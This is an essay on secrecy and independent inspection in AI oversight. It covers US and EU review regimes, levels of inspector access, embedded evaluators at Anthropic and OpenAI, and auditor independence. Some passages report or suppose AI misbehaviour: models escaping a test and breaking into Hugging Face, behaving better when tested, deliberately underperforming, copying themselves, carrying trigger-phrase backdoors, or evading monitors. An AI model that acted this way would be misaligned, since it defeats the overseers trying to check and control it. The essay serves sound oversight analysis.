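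Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these refusals. The one move towards openness since then came on 24 November, when the testing centre published a draft on how to carry out evaluations. The draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February. "SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from using it. The evaluations themselves and the framework remain secret.

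Some parts of this arrangement do better than others on Thompson's test. The public knew from the order that the benchmark would be classified, so critics could object, although there had been no public debate beforehand. For the framework, the public got a remark from an unnamed official in August, and fuller reasons in October only because somebody had sued. The halt to CAISI's publications does worst. It soon stopped being a deep secret, but only because people leaked it to reporters, and the White House did not explain it when asked.

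### The reasons for secrecy

The government's case for secrecy is strongest on hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A foreign government could learn from a published test of hacking ability which attacks American agencies fear most. If the results were published too, it could also learn which models are worth stealing.

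The October letter cites national security as a reason to withhold both the framework and the emails about trusted partners, and warns of "grave damage" from disclosure. It also relies on a 2015 law protecting information that companies share about cyber threats. It says officials derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. That is a serious reason to withhold the names, since companies might stop handing over such lists if their contents became public. The government justifies withholding the draft order by citing the privacy of presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. Officials do need to be able to test a bad argument in a draft without it being published.

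The framework is also voluntary. A developer that dislikes the publicity can refuse to take part, and the government would then lose its 30 days of access to the model. Secrecy may be one condition of cooperation, although no company has publicly demanded it.

These reasons fit some of the records much better than others. The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified, yet in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, but they had shown the text to a group of competing companies, and the published order included two parts of the withheld document, the 30-day review and the early access for trusted partners. It is also hard to see how an attacker could use the assurance that the framework does not restrict open models.

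The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. It wants "specific, targeted restrictions" on those details and publication of the rest, including the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Cato thinks the purpose of a review is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, which a hidden review can't do. Secrecy may also lead people to suspect that a model passed because its developer has friends in the White House, or failed because the developer has enemies there.

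A secret review can make developers more careful, so Cato goes too far when it concludes that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. Forlini reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before its two models returned to the market in June. If that work fixed real weaknesses, people are safer even if they never learn what the weaknesses were.

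A better objection to targeted restrictions is that harmless facts can be revealing when combined. Suppose the government published the list of participating companies and the definition of a covered model. If one company's release then slipped by a month, its rivals could guess that the model had crossed the threshold. This is a reason to think carefully about which facts to publish together, but it hardly justifies withholding all seven pages.

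### What publishing each part would cost

**The definition of a covered model** could be published with little harm. The largest developers have already read it, so secrecy doesn't stop them from designing products to fall just outside it, which is the usual worry about publishing such a definition. The people who can't see it are mainly the public and smaller companies, which can't tell whether they are covered. Publishing it would also let people debate why it excludes open models. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, which is a reason to review open models more carefully before release, but a review might slow down researchers who depend on them.

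**The criteria** are the questions that reviewers ask about a model, such as whether it can find unknown software flaws or evade its developer's controls. Publishing them as broad headings would give an attacker almost no help and would let outsiders look for gaps. In July, for example, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation group, published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy pointed out that the people trying to prevent a repeat still couldn't find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure.

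**The participants** include the developers who submit models and the partners who get to use them early. The developers' names are hardly secret, since reporters named several of those at the August meeting and Google announced that it had given the government early access to one of its models. The partners' names are more sensitive, because a thief who wants an unreleased model would learn which organisations to break into. But favouritism would also do the most damage here, because a bank or software company with early access can find and fix its own flaws before its competitors can. Protect Democracy's request cites reporting on the president's close interest in which companies donate to his political causes. The government could immediately publish how it selects partners, then name them after the model's general release, when there is less to steal. Some partners might still have commercial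 reasons to object.

It is harder to decide whether to publish the thresholds, which determine how capable a model must be before the review applies. The order classifies the process for setting them and lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If the government published a precise threshold for hacking ability, other governments would learn how much of it American agencies think they can withstand, and developers would have a score to stay just below. Publication would let outside experts say whether the threshold is too high, but even Protect Democracy did not ask for this. A less revealing measure would be to announce whenever the threshold changes, and in which direction, so that the public would at least know if the government had relaxed it.

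The case for secrecy is strongest for **the content of the tests**. Publishing exact questions would spoil them for later use, and a realistic hacking exercise may contain methods that work. Jake Taylor, who set up the centre that became CAISI and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, nevertheless wants safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do, and that public, standard tests would help close the gap. That seems right for many ordinary safety tests. For the dangerous ones, CAISI could publish its methods and the questions it no longer uses. Its November draft suggests that it considers at least some discussion of methods safe.

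Some results are much more dangerous to publish than others. A report that a model has found a way into a particular kind of power-station controller should wait until somebody has fixed the controller. Saying whether a model passed or failed under each published heading is much less dangerous, and it would give buyers something to compare with the developer's claims. The case for withholding is weakest for the kind of evaluation that CAISI used to publish on DeepSeek's open models. Anybody can download those models and test them, so withholding the results protects no American company's secrets and mostly keeps them from people who can't afford to run the tests themselves.

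It would make sense to publish the definition and the criteria first, because they are easy to release and readers need them to interpret the results. Legislation could require this, but simply making the review compulsory would not. Faegre Drinker describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties. An agency can keep its standard secret even when the review is mandatory, and a company facing penalties has even more need to know what the standard is.

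### Public rules and confidential reports in the European Union

The European Union has largely separated the rules from the findings. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a published law. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and a public annex lists other grounds on which the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission must publish a list of the models covered, while protecting trade secrets.

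The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time it goes on the market. The report describes the risks the company assessed, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The public doesn't get this report. The company has to publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The officials who read the full report have a legal duty to keep it confidential.

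This does well on Thompson's test. Elected legislators debated the law in public, and the confidentiality rule is one of its articles. A European who thinks officials withhold too much can read what the law allows them to withhold and campaign to change it. Outsiders can also use the published rules in their own work. A university laboratory that finds a problem in a model can ask whether the developer should have caught it under the code, even though the laboratory can't see what the developer told the Commission.

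The European threshold is easier to publish partly because it is based on the number of operations used in training, which reveals nothing about which attacks a government fears. It is also a cruder measure of danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing. A threshold based on hacking ability would track the danger more closely but would be harder to publish safely. The EU combines a simple public number with the power to designate other models on published grounds, giving up some precision so that everyone can see what the threshold is.

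In other respects the American plan is more demanding. It offers officials up to 30 days of access to a covered model before release, whereas the European code relies mainly on the developer's own report on its model. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, but the Act doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before every release. Early access doesn't depend on secret rules, so the United States could keep it while publishing the definition and criteria.

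The rules are public, but Europeans still depend on officials for the findings. If the AI Office reads a model report and does nothing, an outsider can't tell whether the model met the standard or the office missed a problem.

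## What an inspector must be allowed to see

An official who reads only a developer's own report can miss whatever the developer left out, by mistake or on purpose. One remedy is to send in an inspector, but inspectors get very different levels of access. One may have a company laptop and a desk for months, while another has a password to a single model for two weeks. Both may publish the same statement that they found no evidence of a serious fault.

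The value of that sentence depends first on the inspector's access, which has at least five dimensions: systems to see and test, documents to read and copy, people to question, time, and freedom to choose what to look at. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another, because they support different claims.

### Which claims each kind of access supports

An inspector with black-box access, the shallowest kind, sends questions to a finished model and reads the answers, as a customer would. This can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, because one success proves it, but it is much worse at showing that a model can't, since a more skilful tester might have succeeded. Inspectors can test harder if the company switches off its filters, hands over versions from several points in training, and lets them read the raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out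 before it answers. White-box access also lets them examine the numbers inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

Even white-box access to a model doesn't include the software that turns it into a working agent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warned that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

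An inspector needs documents to check what a company did, because examining a model can't show whether managers followed their own release procedure. These documents include test logs, approvals and records of exceptions, preferably written by staff at the time and not for the inspector. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal material and written answers to its questions. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, received an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of extra material from Anthropic, then answers to more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. A company can also find faults while gathering documents for an inspector, which is how Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident.

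Employees know which records exist and which worries nobody wrote down. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees "tell you what you're missing". Interviews are more useful for finding out where to look than for proving a claim, because an employee may be mistaken or may hold back if a manager will hear about the conversation.

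An inspector who visits for two weeks can describe the company only as it was in those two weeks, and has to take its word for the rest of the year. Because clean reports go out of date, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer hold.

Inspectors' freedom to choose what they examine matters most when a company may be hiding something. Suppose 100 internal projects use a company's models, five of them break its safety rules, and the inspectors have time to examine 20. If they choose at random, they have a 68% chance of examining at least one of the five. If only one project breaks the rules, the chance is 20%. But if the company knows which projects break the rules and chooses the 20 to hide them, the chance is zero, however long the inspectors spend on those projects.

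### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Until recently, most outside testing took place shortly before release, on the version of the model that customers would get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reasons why this falls short, and a nonspecialist can follow them. Apollo tests AI models for signs of scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend.

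Some of the worst accidents could happen inside the company, long before release. Staff use new models to write code and run experiments, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. A misaligned model could copy itself somewhere it shouldn't, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo points out that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development than the final version, so testing that version could not have caught the attack.

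The danger depends on the company as much as on the model. The same model is safer in a company whose monitors cover every internal use and whose staff act on the alarms, and an inspector can't learn about either by testing the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, which makes a good score hard to interpret. Records of a model's ordinary work are harder to distort in this way, but only the company has them.

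For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular products, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals regardless of release dates.

Apollo has an interest here, since it now does embedded work of this kind, but its argument is sound without relying on Apollo's word. Testing the finished model is still useful, because millions of people will use that model and other researchers can repeat the tests once it is on sale. They can't repeat an inspection of internal use, so the public has to rely much more on the inspectors.

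### The four AI Assurance Levels

The words "we found no serious fault" don't tell a reader how hard anyone looked, so it would help if inspectors graded their own inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than forty colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A level describes how confident the inspectors are in their conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an inspector could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

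| Level | Time | What inspectors get | What they can catch | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters off if needed; company statements; some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Differences between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
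| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
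| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; short-notice visits; tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The big step is between the second level and the third, because inspectors at the lower two levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They may catch honest mistakes and carelessness, but they are unlikely to catch fraud. A reader who mainly fears that a company is lying should therefore learn little from an AAL-1 or AAL-2 report, however thorough it looks. The first two levels still differ in an important way, since AAL-1 inspectors take most of what the company tells them at face value, whereas AAL-2 inspectors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and rely mainly on direct evidence.

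Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as a baseline for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, and think that even with heavy investment starting soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They guess, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 inspection would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 inspection $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even the last figure is small for a company that trains frontier models. The main obstacles are probably that the company has to show outsiders things it has never shown anyone, and that some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet.

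The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another testing organisation, so some of the people recommending deeper access would also get it. That is a reason to check their argument, but it's hard to see who else would know enough to describe the levels of access in such detail.

A weakness of the scheme is that it reduces several dimensions to one number, even though an inspection can be deep in one and shallow in another. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in most ways. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. But they were studying the pace of research, so their report provides no assurance about,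 say, the company's defences against theft. An inspector who publishes a level should also publish the inspection's depth in each dimension.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. The two companies have since interpreted those words very differently.

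Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to get such access. The company gave the six-member team hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessors. It encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. The team may not see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the internal design (architecture) of the models.

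METR is on the highest of three tiers that Anthropic has set up for evaluators. 春夏冬 explains that on the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what to show evaluators, and they need its approval to publish anything. On the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require them to cut particular kinds of information. The top tier adds employee-like access under the same publication rules. Anthropic's other partners are still at an early stage and have narrower rights.

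OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered four organisations, each with its own subject. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and gives its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

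| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Subversion by models during training, testing and internal use | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in the September pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Tools and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has, with a few exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
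| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require cuts in set categories, and decides what falls within them | Two reports; OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request cuts to non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Right to describe the limits | METR can say whether it thinks a cut was justified | Apollo can explain how cuts and refusals affected its conclusions | Transluce will list what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed |

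The other two agreements at OpenAI are harder to compare. In the first phase of its agreement, METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it gives the public less information than an inspection would.

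"Employee-like access" does not describe the OpenAI arrangements well, and Transluce explicitly rejects that description of its own. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx adds that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

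Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has some merit, since an engineer's offhand remark could be wrong and still end up in headlines. But it also gives OpenAI influence over which of its employees' statements are published. As a safeguard, Apollo can announce when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers would know that information is missing, though not what it is.

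Transluce's staff will be able to examine at least one internal-only model. Outsiders have no other way to study such models, but if the staff find a serious fault that exists only there, they can't publish it. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

Anthropic's terms are clearly more generous, but they are new. METR finished the study of research speed two weeks after the October announcement, and disclosed that Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information from it, not just material in narrow categories. It will take a few reports under the new rules to see how narrow the categories are in practice.

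Both companies let these evaluators in voluntarily, which makes it easier to send them away. Gyges (2026) complains in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges wrote this a month before the terms came out. Anthropic has since given up its veto over publication, but that veto is separate from the power to end the visit. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots at OpenAI expire automatically, so OpenAI doesn't need to end them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Anthropic likens METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners home. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access.

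### Covering the equipment without ending the inspection

These agreements all keep something hidden, and arms inspectors have faced the same problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a member state to request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state where it suspects a violation. The inspected country can't refuse, and may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. But the site could be a missile factory or a drug company's laboratory, which would hold many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

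The treaty's solution is managed access. The site's staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit the chemical analysis of samples to testing for particular banned substances or their traces, so that the inspectors learn nothing else about what the factory makes. They may ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, but the inspectors pick which ones.

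In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered has no connection with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty can't guarantee that this will satisfy the inspectors, so their report must assess how much access and cooperation they got and whether it was enough for them to do their job.

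The AI agreements have copied the right to withhold information and part of the reporting, but little of the duty to answer inspectors' questions in some other way. When Anthropic or OpenAI withholds something, METR or Transluce can object publicly. Neither company has accepted that duty in general, although Anthropic can approve the release of architectural details to METR when they seem relevant to risk. The duty would often be practical to meet. A company that can't show inspectors its customers' conversations could run the inspectors' own search over them and return only the number of matches, much as a chemical test can report only whether a nerve agent is present. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having an AI system analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. That would be useful, though the inspectors would need some way to check the system.

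Managed access has been tested less than its reputation suggests. Britain tried it at its own military sites before countries agreed the convention, and found that it could protect secrets while still letting inspectors work. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure has been rehearsed many times without a real test against a government with something to hide.

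### The code on the desk and the code in the network

Britain's inspections of Huawei equipment provide a much longer record, and they show that inspectors can miss things even with excellent access. Huawei is a Chinese company that makes equipment for telephone networks, and British officials worried that the Chinese government might use that equipment to spy or cause disruption. In 2010, Huawei therefore opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers with British security clearances could examine its products, including the source code. Huawei owned and funded the centre. From 2015, an oversight board led by a senior British cyber security official published its conclusions every year without publishing the code.

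Source code is the version of a program that engineers write and read. Before a machine can run it, other software has to convert it into a binary, a long string of ones and zeros. The centre's engineers read the source code, but the phone companies installed binaries. To confirm that the installed binaries came from the source code they had read, the engineers needed to convert it themselves and check that the results matched.

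They had great trouble doing this because Huawei's build process was so complicated and inconsistent that the same source code didn't reliably produce the same binary. A difference between two binaries may come from a harmless date stamp, or from something that somebody added after the inspectors had finished reading the source code. In its 2018 and 2019 reports, the board said it could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks of using Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it also found no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before.

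The reports also described the quality of the work in detail. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, so a flaw in an old version might need fixing in dozens of places. The British authorities blamed such defects on poor engineering rather than on the Chinese state. Poor engineering can leave openings for any attacker.

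The reports show that inspectors can publish a damaging and informative verdict without revealing the secrets they examined. But the reports did not settle Britain's policy on Huawei. In July 2020 the government decided to remove the company from Britain's 5G networks, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from the chips it used and made its future products harder to vouch for.

AI inspectors face a similar problem. A company might show them one version of a model while its staff or customers use another, perhaps with further training or different instructions. This needn't be cheating, because developers change their models all the time. At AAL-2, inspectors would take statistical signatures of the tested model's typical answers and compare them with the model in use. In one way this is easier than comparing Huawei's binaries, because the inspectors can question both versions directly.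 But similar answers to a set of test questions don't prove that two models are identical, since somebody could have trained one of them to behave differently only when it sees a particular phrase.

### Whether inspectors leak

Companies reasonably object that every inspector is one more person who could lose or sell their secrets. Evaluators also tend to work for several rival companies. An evaluator that holds private information from several leading developers is an attractive target for a spy agency, possibly more so than any single developer, and has far less money to spend on security.

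METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. Although neither incident is known to have exposed a frontier developer's secrets, two near misses in three months are enough to take the objection seriously.

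The simplest safeguard is to bring the inspectors to the information. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's hardware, and OpenAI will provide devices and workspace for Transluce's staff. The secrets then stay on machines that the company already defends, and a break-in at the evaluator's office would reveal much less. The main remaining risk is what inspectors remember or write down and take with them. Huawei's centre worked similarly, with cleared staff and a dedicated site.

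Anthropic also separates its six visitors from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This limits how far secrets can spread. But because the six can't freely ask colleagues what a strange result means, they may be a little less likely to recognise a fault.

Withholding the most valuable information altogether is safer still. Anthropic says it withholds its architecture because a leak would do a lot of damage and the information usually has little to do with risk. That is probably right for most inspections, but not if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Inspectors who rely on reading the chain of thought would need to know about that change. If the company must approve any exception, inspectors can get this information only if they know enough to ask for it.

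Finally, a company can vet the people it lets in. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security risks, confidentiality concerns and conflicts of interest. Some vetting is unavoidable, but a company could use the same power to keep out the critics it least wants to face. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this risk by letting a country object to individual inspectors when their names go on a standing list, but not remove anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of the inspection.

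## Whether the inspector is free to report what it finds

A company that vets its inspectors has some say over who judges it. In most industries, companies have far more say because they usually hire and pay the people who audit their accounts, rate their bonds or certify their food. An inspector in that position may see and understand every document and still publish a clean report. The detection rate therefore depends on the inspector's candour as well as on access and skill.

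Independence is freedom from this kind of pressure, and a reader can judge how much of it an inspector has by asking five questions:

1. Who chooses the inspector?
2. Who pays it?
3. Who can dismiss it or end its access?
4. Who controls what it publishes?
5. Where do its staff come from, and where do they go next?

The last question matters because people go easy on their friends and on companies where they hope to work. The answers show how much pressure somebody could put on an inspector, but not that anybody has done so.

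### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements change what inspectors report comes from factories in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with Gujarat's state pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

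Since 1996 Gujarat had required such plants to commission a pollution audit every year. Auditors visited in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's air and water, and sent the results to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, plants and auditors told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

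The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system and left the rest under the existing one. Under the reform, engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a fifth of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some of the plants outside the reform, which gave the researchers true readings for both groups.

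| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, a flat $900 |
| Re-checks that auditors knew about | None | One reading in five |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit, depending on accuracy |
| Readings truly within the legal limit | 56% | About 62% |
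| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | About 85% | About 67% |

Ordinary auditors therefore falsely passed about 29% of all readings, and auditors under the reform about 5%. The cheating was clearest for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke. Ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the ordinary auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, where a regulator was unlikely to question them. Auditors under the reform still reported 39% of dust readings in that narrow range, when the true share was 14%.

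These figures allow an estimate of the detection rate in real inspections. Assuming auditors never failed a reading that was truly within the limit, ordinary auditors reported about 35% of violations and reformed auditors about 86%. A reading passed by an ordinary auditor had a 66% chance of being within the limit, compared with 92% under the reform.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the firms still reported more violations at the reformed plants. The same firms told the truth more often when lying no longer brought them business, so the reform didn't work simply by bringing in more honest auditors.

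The reformed plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at ordinary plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Capping a few extreme readings at ordinary plants reduces the average effect to about 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

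Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They think the parts depended on each other. An auditor with higher pay and no re-checks could keep the money without changing anything, and one who faced re-checks but still depended on plants for work would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, because the pollution they reported at the reformed plants jumped just as the bonuses began. The researchers warn that the benefits might shrink over time, for example if the people doing the re-checks began colluding with the auditors.

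### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI evaluators too. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Surat, and the evidence from firms that worked under both systems suggests that a good reputation elsewhere does little to prevent leniency.

The re-checks are much harder to copy. A college could send someone with the same instruments to the same chimney and compare the two readings. A second team could repeat parts of an AI inspection in a similar way, by rerunning a scored test on the same version of a model or rereading a random sample of the transcripts that the first team had read. But to re-check METR's judgement that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, a second team would need the same access for weeks, and the company would have to share its secrets with more people. The two teams could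 still disagree in good faith, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had been lenient.

Gujarat also had more inspectors to choose from. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working there, whereas only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model from the inside. Random assignment achieves less when there are only three inspectors to choose from, especially if each specialises in a different risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which surely applies to AI companies.

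Finally, the plants had reason to fear an honest report, because it went to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. An honest report on an AI company may change little if no regulator, insurer or large customer is willing to act on it.

### METR and Anthropic

METR does well on pay but less well on the other four questions. It is funded mainly by donations, many from foundations, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its study of research speed at Anthropic but used free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. These tokens are worth money, and a company could stop supplying them. But unlike the Gujarat auditors' income, METR's doesn't depend on pleasing the companies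 it inspects.

METR is more open to influence on the other questions. Anthropic chose it, and Amodei named it as an example when he promised to let evaluators in. Anthropic can end METR's access and require cuts to what METR publishes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

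Gyges quotes that disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had dated or lived with people at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job, and finds the idea that it could check Anthropic "so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight". The article *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a critic associated with the campaign group ControlAI, argues more broadly that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from the companies.

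People now expect METR to act as an auditor, but in a statement excerpted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it once denied ever meaning to present itself as one, or to present its work as "meaningful oversight or accountability". It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, and said its priority was to develop methods that governments or other evaluators could use. METR has since taken on much deeper work, including investigations of incidents, so the statement doesn't settle what it can do now. But it is a reason not to assume that a company has been audited just because METR has had access to it.

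METR's conduct is the best reply to Gyges. In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. When Anthropic made heavy cuts to the study of research speed, METR said so and published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would have little reason to do any of this. Even the social ties that Gyges objects to are known because METR wrote about them.

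METR's disagreement with Anthropic probably did the company little harm, because METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody outside knows what METR would do with a finding that could delay a profitable release. METR also has a continuing relationship with Anthropic to protect. Before its November work, it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and, the following March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Everyone involved knows that if the leading companies stopped admitting METR, it would lose much of what makes it useful to donors and the public.

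Gyges is right that METR can't check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank, because it has no power to make the company do anything. Its reports can still be useful. Any pressure METR feels is likely to push it towards reassurance, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement. Conflicts of interest are a poor explanation for a finding that a threshold has plausibly been crossed, but readers have to consider them when METR finds that risks are low.

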